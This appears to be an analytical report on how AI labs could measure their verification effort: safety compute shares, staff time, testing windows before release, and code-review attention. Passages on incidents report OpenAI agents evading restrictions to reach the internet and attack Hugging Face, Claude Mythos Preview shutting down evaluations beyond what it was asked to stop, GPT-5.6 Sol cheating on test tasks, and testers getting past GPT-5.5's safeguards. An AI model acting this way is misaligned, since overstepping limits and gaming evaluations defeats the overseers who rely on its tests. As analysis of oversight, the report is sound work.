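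The wording would have made the pledge hard to check even if OpenAI had published its records. "Secured" might mean chips already running or chips under contract, and the company could have supplied the 20% all at once or over several years. The phrase "to date" also limited the pledge to compute secured by mid-2023. According to company figures cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If "secured" meant chips already running, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full by giving the team 0.04 gigawatts, which is a fifth of the 2023 figure but only about 2% of the 2025 figure.

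### What one week can hide

A large training run can change every share in a weekly figure, even when the safety researchers do exactly the same work. Consider a lab that uses 100 units of research compute a week, of which 40 go to one large run, 54 to other capabilities research and 6 to safety research. If the large run ends and the lab gives those chips to customers, the safety share of research compute rises from 6% to 10%. If the large run continues and the lab starts a second one on 50 units of newly installed chips, the share falls to 4%.

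This could have happened during OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach. Constantin reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, while running smaller training jobs and evaluations. A snapshot from those two weeks would probably have shown an unusually high share of computing power going to verification. Part of the rise would have been a real increase in verification, since staff were testing the company's defences, but part would have come from the drop in training.

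Neither EconoTimes nor IT之家 reports whether Anthropic had a large run under way in its July week, so the 6% could be above or below the company's usual level. Evaluations also bunch together before a release. A lab could pick a flattering week, or get one by luck if it chose at random.

Measuring over a longer period solves much of this if the lab adds up the compute before dividing. If the hypothetical lab has three weeks at 60 units and one at 150, and uses 6 units for safety research each week, the four weekly percentages average 8.5%. But the lab used 24 of its 330 units for safety, which is 7.3%. The average is higher because it gives a quiet week as much weight as a busy one. Reporting the largest training run separately would also help, because readers could then calculate the share with and without it.

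### A constant share of growing compute

Over a year or more, growth in total compute matters more than the timing of any one run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), written for Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the third quarter of 2026 at just under $10 billion. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year.

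If a lab's computing power grows fourfold each year, a constant share of it provides four times as much after one year and 16 times as much after two. The lab could halve its safety share from 6% to 3% over a year and still double the computing power it uses for safety. Cutting the share to 1.5% would keep the amount flat. A lab's safety effort can therefore grow while its share falls, although the amount of work that needs checking may be growing faster still.

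Taking 6% of the full $10 billion, or $600 million a quarter, would overstate Anthropic's safety compute, because the $10 billion includes the cost of serving customers and the 6% applies only to research. Epoch AI, citing press reports, puts Anthropic's spending on cloud compute in 2025 at $6.8 billion and the cost of training its models at $4.1 billion, or about 60% of that. If research still took 60% in the third quarter of 2026, and 6% of research compute went to safety throughout the quarter, a rough estimate is that safety research used about $360 million of compute. If customers had come to use two thirds of the total, the estimate falls to about $200 million.

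Even the lower amount is nearly half of what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. But dollars are only a rough guide to computing power, because prices change. Epoch AI notes that the hourly price of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024, so the same budget bought more computing by the end of that period. If a lab publishes its safety compute in H100-equivalent hours alongside the percentage, readers don't have to guess about customers or prices.

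## Measuring the share of staff, time and money

Reading a colleague's code or puzzling over an odd result uses almost no computing power, so compute records leave out much of the checking that people do. A lab can measure this work by counting staff, recording their time, asking them about it or adding up what it costs. Chan and colleagues propose a metric of each kind and rate each one on how feasible it is for a company to collect and how sensitive the results are, meaning how much publishing them could harm the company or its staff.

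| What the lab measures | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |

Chan and colleagues designed these metrics mainly to track the automation of research and its effects, so a lab has to adapt them to measure the share of staff, time and money it spends on verification.

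### Counting people by role

Personnel departments already record roles and pay, so a headcount needs little new work. Chan and colleagues would count researchers team by team, leaving out business, marketing and legal staff and people who build products on top of existing models. To get a verification share, the lab decides which roles count as verification and adds them up in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their week on evaluations count as one. It should also state the date of the count and whether it includes contractors, since labs may hire outsiders to attack their models.

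Much of the sensitivity comes from data that labs don't need for calculating a verification share. Chan and colleagues also want to know how researchers' performance varies, and they suggest salaries as one possible indicator. Publishing salaries could draw public criticism and cause friction among staff, but a lab can report how many people do verification without disclosing what they earn.

The choice of denominator matters as much here as it does for compute. If 60 people do verification at a company with 600 researchers and 3,000 employees, they make up 10% of the researchers but 2% of the employees. Hiring 1,000 salespeople would cut the second figure to 1.5% without changing the first.

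### Recording time

A job title doesn't show how someone spends their working time. For the time metric, Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses an AI model to sort the activity on a researcher's screen into categories, such as writing code, analysing results, directing an AI assistant or reviewing its output. The company would report the mean and median percentage of time spent on each category and track how they change.

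Their list has a category for reviewing AI output but none for evaluation. A researcher testing whether a model deceives people would probably appear under "running and monitoring experiments", alongside researchers trying to make the model stronger. The screen may look the same for both, so the software also needs data on the project's purpose.

Diaries are a cheaper alternative. Staff can record their hours at the end of each day or answer a short prompt at random moments. Prompting 100 people five times a day for ten working days would give 5,000 answers. If people said they were doing verification in 20% of them, the sampling error would be about one percentage point either way, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be similar. A diary can include an hour spent thinking about a problem on a walk, which screen software would miss. But people who know that their managers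 want more review may overstate how much they do.

Chan and colleagues treat privacy as one of the main problems to solve before a lab can use software that watches screens. A lab could delete the images once the software has classified them and report figures only for groups large enough to hide individuals. Reporting only broad categories would also protect commercial secrets, because a detailed breakdown could reveal what a company is working on.

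Like approval records, neither method can tell careful reading from approving changes unread.

### Asking staff

Surveys can cover what the other records leave out, such as whether AI has made checking easier. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how much faster AI makes each type of task, how many hours a week it saves and how their work has shifted. Comparing answers from safety and pre-training teams could show whether AI is speeding up one kind of research more than the other. The main practical difficulty is that people tire of surveys and stop answering.

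*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, with follow-up interviews of 53 of them. On average, survey respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. For a year earlier, they estimated 28% and 20%. Both pairs of estimates came from the same survey, so the apparent growth depends on how well respondents remembered the previous year.

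People are also poor judges of their own speed. Anthropic cites an experiment by METR in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, overestimated how much AI had helped them. Even if people report their productivity accurately, their individual gains may not make research faster, since a quicker engineer may still have to wait for chips or a decision. In the survey, 14% of respondents said Claude had more than doubled their productivity. A year later, with stronger models, Anthropic still did not believe its research as a whole was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

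For verification, the most useful question is how people used the time they saved. Respondents generally reported spending a little less time on each type of task and producing much more. Some spent longer, partly because they had to clean up Claude's code or understand how it worked. Anthropic could not tell whether people used the saved time to review Claude's work, start new projects or go home. A lab could ask this directly and ask the same people again every few months, so they don't have to recall a whole year.

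Survey questions also need careful wording. More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude, but some may have counted only work that needs no checking, while others included work that needs a light check.

### Dedicated teams and checking by everyone

Engineers told Anthropic in interviews that they check Claude's output themselves, especially when the work is complex or the stakes are high. A count of safety staff would not include this work.

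Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, five of whom work full-time on an evaluation team. The other 95 spend a tenth of their time checking their own and each other's work, which equals the work of 9.5 full-time people. Counting only the evaluation team gives a verification share of 5%, while time records give 14.5%. If the lab then moves the team's members into other groups, where they continue the same work, the share measured by team headcount falls to zero, while the share measured by time stays at 14.5%.

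The mean and median share of time that staff spend on verification together show whether a lab concentrates the work in a few people or spreads it across everyone. If 20 of 100 people do nothing but verification and the rest do none, the mean is 20% and the median is zero. If all 100 spend a fifth of their time on it, both are 20%.

People who built a system know where it is likely to break, but they also want it to work, and they can quietly skip their own checks when a deadline approaches. A separate team has less to gain from an early release, and outsiders can see if the company cuts it. But its members may know the code less well, and colleagues may assume that checking is no longer their job. If a lab publishes both a headcount and a time share, readers can notice when it moves from one arrangement to the other.

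### Splitting the money

Chan and colleagues call compute's part of research spending the capital share:

capital share = research compute costs ÷ all research spending × 100

The denominator includes compute, staff and other costs. Companies already track these amounts for budgets and taxes, and tax rules include a standard definition of research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the figure confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals, because outsiders could still learn something about how a company works from its individual figure.

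A rising capital share may mean that agents are replacing people. It may also mean larger training runs, more expensive chips or waste. Separate figures for compute used by agents and compute used for training would help distinguish these causes.

A lab can use the same accounts to calculate the share of its spending that goes to verification, once it has measured verification's share of staff costs and of compute. In this invented example, verification takes 20% of staff costs and 4% of compute in both years, and the lab has no other research costs.

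| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Research compute | $4 billion | $9 billion |
| Capital share | 80% | 90% |
| Spending on verification | $360 million | $560 million |
| Verification share of research spending | 7.2% | 5.6% |

In the second year, the lab spends over 50% more on verification. Verification's shares of staff spending and of compute spending are both unchanged, but its share of the total falls because compute makes up more of the budget. Staff account for only a tenth of that year's budget, so a lab like this could not meet the proposal to spend a third of research budgets on safety just by hiring or reassigning people.

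### What outsiders can estimate

People outside a lab can count some of its staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that Anthropic had 40 full-time technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. One reader replied that DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noted that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, which suggested that he was still missing many people across the field. McAleese agreed that he might be underestimating the labs, and that his method leaves out staff who work on safety only part of the time.

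In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) made a later, rough count of safety roles. She found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, about 13 times McAleese's figure.

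OpenAI probably did not hire that many safety researchers within a few months. McAleese counted only technical research, while a broader count could include policy staff and people who handle abuse by users. Mentat notes that the column does not define a safety role, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the definition. The 3.4% is a share of all employees, so it would be higher as a share of research staff.

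Job advertisements are another source, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of those from Anthropic and OpenAI. Advertisements can reveal a lab's new direction early. For example, Epoch AI inferred from nine robotics vacancies at DeepMind that the company was building a humanoid robot. But vacancies show where a lab wants to grow, not how many people already work there, and they miss staff who change teams. Stock market filings, such as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), are more reliable for totals. They normally include the number of employees and the amount spent on research, though companies don't have to say what share of either went to checking.

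*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) instead estimates safety's share from the titles of published research. It covers 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Finke used a Google model, Gemini-Flash-3, to estimate from each title the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a trend for each company to estimate how safety's share had changed.

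OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly and Anthropic's fell. The uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, so the study is weak evidence for ranking the three companies. The number of posts is also small. Anthropic published about 17 a year, and if each had a 40% chance of being about safety, the share in a single year could easily be anywhere between 20% and 60%. Rounding may add more error, because ten titles that each have a 40% probability of being about safety should include about four safety posts but count as none after rounding.

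The main weakness is that labs choose what to publish and where. A commenter on Finke's cross-post pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the study had missed. Moving posts there can lower the measured share without any change in the research. If a lab publishes ten safety posts and ten others, the share is 50%, but if five of the safety posts go to a site the study doesn't count, it drops to 33%.

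Another reader objected that labs rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so the public record omits much of the work that safety research should be compared with. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers safety's share of its output. Finke accepts that blog posts and papers don't represent equal amounts of work, and suggests that Anthropic's decline might only mean that its product teams have become more vocal. The trends are therefore better evidence of what labs publicise than of how researchers spend their time. Adding the missing blog and weighting papers by their number of authors would help, but outsiders still couldn't count unpublished work.

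### Adding the work that agents do

As agents do more of a lab's work, even a perfect record of staff time covers less of it. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026, which suggests how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 researchers do verification, and its agents do the work of another 300 people, with the equivalent of 15 on verification. Staff records would show 20% of the work going to verification, but the share across staff and agents is 35 out of 400, or about 9%.

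| | People | Agents, as equivalent people | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Verification | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Verification share | 20% | 5% | 8.75% |

The share of staff doing verification is still 20%, as it was before the lab used agents. But each person doing verification then had the work of four others to check. Now, counting agents by the number of people whose work they do, each has the work of more than ten. To bring the combined share of staff and agents back to 20% without reassigning staff, the lab would need agents to do the verification work of 60 people instead of 15.

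As the number of agents grows, the combined share approaches the agents' share. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. If 20% of the 100 people and 5% of 10,000 agents worked on verification, the combined share would be 5.15%. Moving another 20 people into verification would raise it only to 5.35%.

The 300 for the agents' work is hard to estimate. A lab could take a random sample of agents' tasks, estimate how long a skilled person would need for each, and scale up to all the tasks. Some of that work would not have been done without AI, as Anthropic's staff said of 27% of the work they did with Claude. If the lab in the example left out a quarter of its agents' work, and none of that quarter was verification, the combined share would rise to 10.8% (35 out of 325). Leaving out such work makes sense for throwaway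 charts, but not for extra code that goes into a training program, which needs checking whether or not a person would have written it.

The 15 is just as uncertain, because an agent's quick scan of a program may be worth much less than a person's careful review. If the lab counts agents' verification at half weight, the combined share falls to 6.9%.

A lab should also publish separate figures for people and agents. If it gave its agents all the verification that its 20 people do, and those people took over an equal amount of the agents' other work, the combined share would still be 8.75%, even though no one on the staff would be doing verification.

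## Measuring the time allowed for testing before use and release

A lab can have a large evaluation team and plenty of chips but still give its testers only three days with a new model. Shares of compute and staff time measure how much checking a lab did over a period, not whether the lab did that checking before people relied on the model. To find that out, a lab has to record a few dates for each model and report the gaps between them.

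### The dates to record

The last column of this table gives the dates for an invented model.

| Event | Which day to record | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Training finished | The last planned training run ends | 1 March |
| First internal use | Staff outside the testing teams can use the model | 3 March |
| Outside testers admitted | Their access works, whenever the lab invited them | 16 March |
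| Final version fixed | Neither the model nor its safeguards change after this day | 20 March |
| Tests finished | Testers have analysed the results | 26 March |
| Decision taken | Managers approve the release | 27 March |
| Public release | Any customer can use the model | 31 March |

The shorter intervals are more informative than the 30 days between training and release that this lab could advertise. Staff used the model for 23 days before testing was complete, so any dangerous behaviour could have appeared inside the company first. Testers had six days with the version that customers received. Managers then took one day to decide whether to release it, which left little time to argue about a strange result or repeat the test.

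A short gap between the end of testing and the decision doesn't prove that managers ignored the results, since clean results need little discussion. If the gap is one day for every model, whatever the tests found, the lab probably sets its release dates in advance. When managers decide before the tests finish, the lab should report the gap as a negative number, not zero.

The definition of the final version should include safeguards because labs often change them late. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not verify the final configuration. AISI would have needed more time with the finished product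 to check the fix.

Tests can also look finished before they are. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on testing the model, when it released the model on 3 September. A correction dated 22 September, 19 days later, revised the scores on a health benchmark that staff had set up wrongly.

Some models have two release dates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced a preview for a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the US government's request, with general release planned for the following weeks. A lab should record both dates so that it can't report only the one that makes its testing period look longer.

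### From calendar days to full test runs

A count of calendar days overstates how much testing took place. Outside testers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their programs send it requests, and the lab limits how many requests they can send. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that researchers often share a single limited connection with other testers. They quickly reach the limit and can't run large evaluations in the time they have.

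To estimate the effective testing time, a lab or an evaluator can count how many times the whole set of tests could run on the final version:

full runs = hours of testing on the final version × requests allowed per hour ÷ requests per run

Outside testers had access to the invented model from 16 to 26 March, or ten calendar days. A full run takes 60,000 requests, and the connection allows 2,500 an hour, so a tester with sole use of the connection needs 24 hours per run.

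| What reduces the testing time | Hours left | Full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: ten days around the clock | 240 | 10 |
| Two days to get the test software working | 192 | 8 |
| Two days at the end to analyse results | 144 | 6 |
| Two days of tests on an earlier version | 96 | 4 |
| Another tester uses half of the connection | 96 | 2 |

The ten days allow two full runs. If a software fault spoils one, the testers have only one result and can't tell how much of it was due to chance. The lab could double the number of runs by allowing four more days or by doubling the request limit, and the higher limit wouldn't delay the release.

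Testers may also have to discard runs in which the model cheated. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR was estimating the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model could complete in 50% of attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. More time on the same tests might not have helped, because METR would first have needed tasks on which the model couldn't cheat.

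A count of runs covers only automated tests. For manual work, such as writing prompts to get past a model's safeguards, the equivalent figure is the number of person-days spent testing the final version.

### How long testers have had

Testers have complained since at least 2025 that labs give them too little time. In April of that year, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models told the Financial Times that they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally have taken several months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. In July 2026, testers told Axios that they sometimes got days instead of weeks. They did not name the labs, so readers can't tell how common this is. Testers who depend on a lab's goodwill for access may also hesitate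 to complain publicly.

Published dates allow a partial check of testing time. The blogger miclchen collected these dates from system cards and evaluators' reports for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and checking a sample by hand.

| Model | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
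| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days, on two pre-release versions |

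The first figure for o3 comes from OpenAI and the second from METR, and they agree if OpenAI counted working days. Unless a lab states whether it means calendar days or working days, readers can't tell whether 15 days is about two weeks or three.

The time allowed for testing has not declined steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days in 2024 to three weeks in 2025, then fell to two weeks, while AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell by more than half in under three months. The list is incomplete because many system cards give no duration. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided, including the final version, but not when access began or ended.

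The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker than the press reports suggest, because the six months may be the length of the whole testing programme and not the time each tester had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch, but miclchen found no statement of how long each expert had the model.

The clearest evidence that a short testing window changes the outcome comes from Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received one version 12 days before launch and a second two days later. It judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. A count of evaluators with access would still include Apollo.

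### What the rules require

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, gives the most specific official figure. Companies that sign it promise their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code offers "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most kinds of severe risk and most test methods. It also calls for enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them, which affects how much testing teams can do in that time.

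The same standards apply to independent outside evaluators. Companies have to use them unless the new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they looked early and found nobody qualified. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code asks for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. They found that evaluators' access before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. A longer window lets evaluators build tests for the particular model and rerun them, but it takes up the lab's staff time and may delay the release.

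The testing time for GPT-5 came close to the EU's example of 20 business days. METR received the model on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before its release on 7 August, and shared preliminary results after about 17. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the EU figure. That alone does not show a breach, because the figure is an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

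The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns the government's access to models rather than the time evaluators have to test them. It calls for a voluntary framework covering models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final text rules out using the framework to create a licensing requirement.

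The European and American figures are almost equal in length, since 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days. The EU figure is an example of enough time for testing, but the American one is an upper limit on early access, so a company that gave the government one afternoon would be within the limit. The American period also ends with the release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public release, and the order guarantees no time for independent evaluators.

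### Harm before release

Both rules set release as the deadline, but a model can do harm before then. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argued in a post quoted by Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could already cause damage during training or internal tests. METR wrote in its report on GPT-5 that developers should ideally evaluate such dangers before or during training.

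In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events to May, when agents in training runs found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, despite the company's efforts to prevent this. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests, and agents that were stuck on their tasks searched other companies' systems for answers.

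The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the company disclosed its role two days later.

The model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no release date to count back from. Requiring tests before internal use would not have been enough either, since the harm happened during a test. A lab therefore also needs to record the first day a model can act through tools, including in training, and the safeguards in place by then. The incident is also a reason to measure the time between the first warning and an effective response, which here was nearly eight weeks.

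Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview before internal use missed the model's most concerning behaviours, which appeared only once staff were using it under monitoring. Anthropic had for the first time held a model back for 24 hours of alignment tests before most staff could use it as an agent. These tests look for signs that a model would act against its makers' wishes. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Staff then recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations belonging to everyone else.

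The system card came out on 7 April, according to *Overview*, hugobowne's guide to the card. That was 42 days after internal use began. A lab that waited for every test to finish before letting staff use a model would have avoided these incidents, but it might have released the model without knowing about the behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chose a compromise for GPT-6 Astra. The model had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most staff could use it. A lab that does this should record the start dates of restricted and broad use separately.

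The release date still has the practical advantage of being visible to outsiders. The public knows when staff began using Mythos Preview only because Anthropic published the date, and anyone enforcing a rule about internal use would need the lab's records. Release is also when people outside the lab can start to misuse a model. It makes sense to measure the time allowed for misuse tests up to release, and the time allowed for tests of the model's own behavior up to first internal use.

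### When a shorter window is enough

Faster tests can make up for a shorter testing period. In its 24-hour check, Anthropic ran about a dozen kinds of test at once, one of which replayed a week of real staff requests to see how the new model would respond. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

Running many test tasks matters most for catching rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 54,000 tasks has only a 42% chance of catching it at least once, and the lab would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance. At 54,000 tasks a day, that would take between five and six days. With ten times the computing power, the lab could finish in about 13 hours, so it could shorten the testing period without reducing its chance of catching the behaviour.

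This works only for tests that computers can run and that resemble real use. Anthropic had trouble building automated tests that imitated the very long sessions in which Mythos Preview behaved worst, and it found that the one-day limit had led staff to focus on the most blatant failures. More of the same short tests would not have fixed either problem, and they would not help with a model that can distinguish tests from real use.

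Expert testing is harder to speed up than automated testing. Anthropic had specialists probe Mythos Preview for help with biological weapons and ran trials in which biologists worked with the model. Because this took longer, it used an earlier version and relied on automated scores to argue that the released model was no more dangerous in this respect. That is reasonable if the two versions are alike, but it means that these expert tests were not run on the final model. A lab that shortens its testing period should therefore publish the number of expert days spent on the final version alongside the number of automated runs, since expert testing can fall to zero even as automated runs increase.

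## Measuring how closely people check work done by AI

A lab's code-review records come closer to measuring reviewers' attention than counts of staff hours and testing days do, because they preserve what reviewers wrote about each change and when. The counts don't show whether reviewers read the work they approved.

### Code review as evidence of understanding

At most software companies, an engineer needs a colleague's approval before merging a change into a shared program's code. The engineer submits the proposed change, often called a pull request, and the colleague reads it, comments on particular lines and may ask for corrections before approving it.

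To review a code change well, the reviewer has to work out what it does. Review has therefore long served as evidence that at least one person besides the author understood the change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls review "fundamentally a comprehension activity" and cites two earlier studies. In Bacchelli and Bird (2013), reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) found that participation in review predicted how many defects appeared after release. Review matters even more when an agent writes the change, because the reviewer may be the first person to read it.

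An approval alone is weak evidence that someone checked the work closely. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and the company warns that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The high rate might only mean that most requests are harmless, so a better test is how often people stop a harmful one. *Approval is not oversight*, a blog post by the software vendor Unless, reports that human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in an Anthropic trial with 1,053 paid testers. Careful code review probably catches more than a quick decision about one command, but the trial suggests that people can approve a command with very little checking.

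### Review rate, comments and delay

A lab can calculate three measures from its review records:

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate | Share of merged changes that a person other than the author reviewed | A glance counts as much as an hour of reading |
| Comments per thousand lines | Reviewers' comments on particular lines, divided by thousands of lines added or deleted | It falls if the code gets better, as well as if reviewers read less |
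| Review delay | Time from submission to the first review by a person | A short delay may mean prompt or careless review, and a long one careful review or a backlog |

Suppose a team merges 200 changes in a week. Colleagues review 150 of them, which contain 40,000 lines, and leave 120 comments. The review rate is 75%, and there are 3 comments per thousand reviewed lines. If the other 50 changes contain 10,000 lines, dividing the comments by all merged lines would give 2.4 per thousand. The lab should state which denominator it uses, because the figure for all merged lines also falls when reviewers skip more changes.

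Review delay includes the time a change waits for someone to open it. If a reviewer opens a 1,000-line change after five hours and approves it two minutes later, the delay is about five hours, but the reviewer spent at most two minutes reading. If the lab's software records when reviewers open a change, the time from opening to approval is more useful. It is still an upper limit on reading time, since people leave windows open while they do other things.

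### Other signs of attention

Line-by-line code review may be disappearing at AI labs. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who described the steps by which organisations adopt AI and put Anthropic at the third, where people manage agents by exception and rely on automatic reviews.

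If people understand their work in some other way, code-review figures will miss it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose five categories of proxy metric, most of which depend on transcripts of staff working with agents:

| Category | What a lab would look for |
|---|---|
| Specification | How concretely people describe what they want, and whether they maintain that description as the work changes |
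| Interaction | How much people probe, question and redirect the agent |
| Inspection | How often and for how long people examine what the agent produced |
| Documentation | How complete and accurate the written explanation is, and how much people revised it |
| Review | How often people review the code, how soon, and how much they comment |

Two researchers might each ask an agent to speed up the program that loads training data. One types a single sentence and accepts the result when the tests pass. The other states that the order of the examples must not change, asks why the agent removed a check, opens the altered files and corrects the documentation. The merged code could be identical, and a colleague might approve both changes without comment, so only the first four categories would distinguish the researchers.

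Anthropic's economic research includes a measure of who makes the decisions in coding sessions. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in a session and attributes each one to Claude or the user. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. A lab could track the same two percentages among its own researchers. These wouldn't measure how well the researchers understood the work, because a person can choose an approach without understanding how the agent carried it out.

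Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how often people intervene in an agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues consider these the closest published proxy for understanding, but the figures don't show whether a person read the code and found a mistake or saw a test fail and told the agent to try again.

Bodkin and colleagues intend the metrics to help auditors decide where to look more closely, for instance which staff to examine orally about their work. They don't set a minimum acceptable level of understanding, and they don't treat steady figures as proof that understanding is good. No lab has publicly piloted the full set of metrics.

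### Review in open-source AI projects

Labs keep their review records private, so Bodkin and colleagues studied AI projects that develop their code in public on GitHub. The study covers 224 organisations, with 1,278 code repositories from 179 AI developers and 857 AI-related repositories from 45 organisations with wider interests. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before today's coding agents, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. People merged between 54,000 and 162,000 changes each quarter.

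The study counts only reviews, comments and merges made within eight weeks of a change's submission, so that it treats old and new changes alike. It counts at most 20 comments per reviewer on any one change to limit the influence of unusual cases.

The study detects AI from traces that coding tools leave, such as a signature in the code's history, an agent's account name or a standard label on the working copy. These traces appeared in about 3% of submitted changes in late 2025 and 17% by the second quarter of 2026. The true share of changes involving AI is higher, because some tools leave no traces and some projects' procedures erase them, so the group without detected AI contains an unknown amount of AI-written code.

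A third group consists of changes from 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in at least one quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call any account with this volume a fleet operator, whether or not it uses AI.

| Type of change | Review rate, early 2024 | Review rate, June 2026 | Comments per thousand lines, early 2024 | Comments per thousand lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
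| Detected AI | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.44 |
| Bulk accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

For changes without detected AI, the review rate stayed near 80% throughout, but comments per line fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate. For AI-assisted changes, the number of comments per line was 36% of that same rate, which is used as the baseline because no AI changes were detected in early 2024. A lab that tracked only its review rate would have missed the drop in comments.

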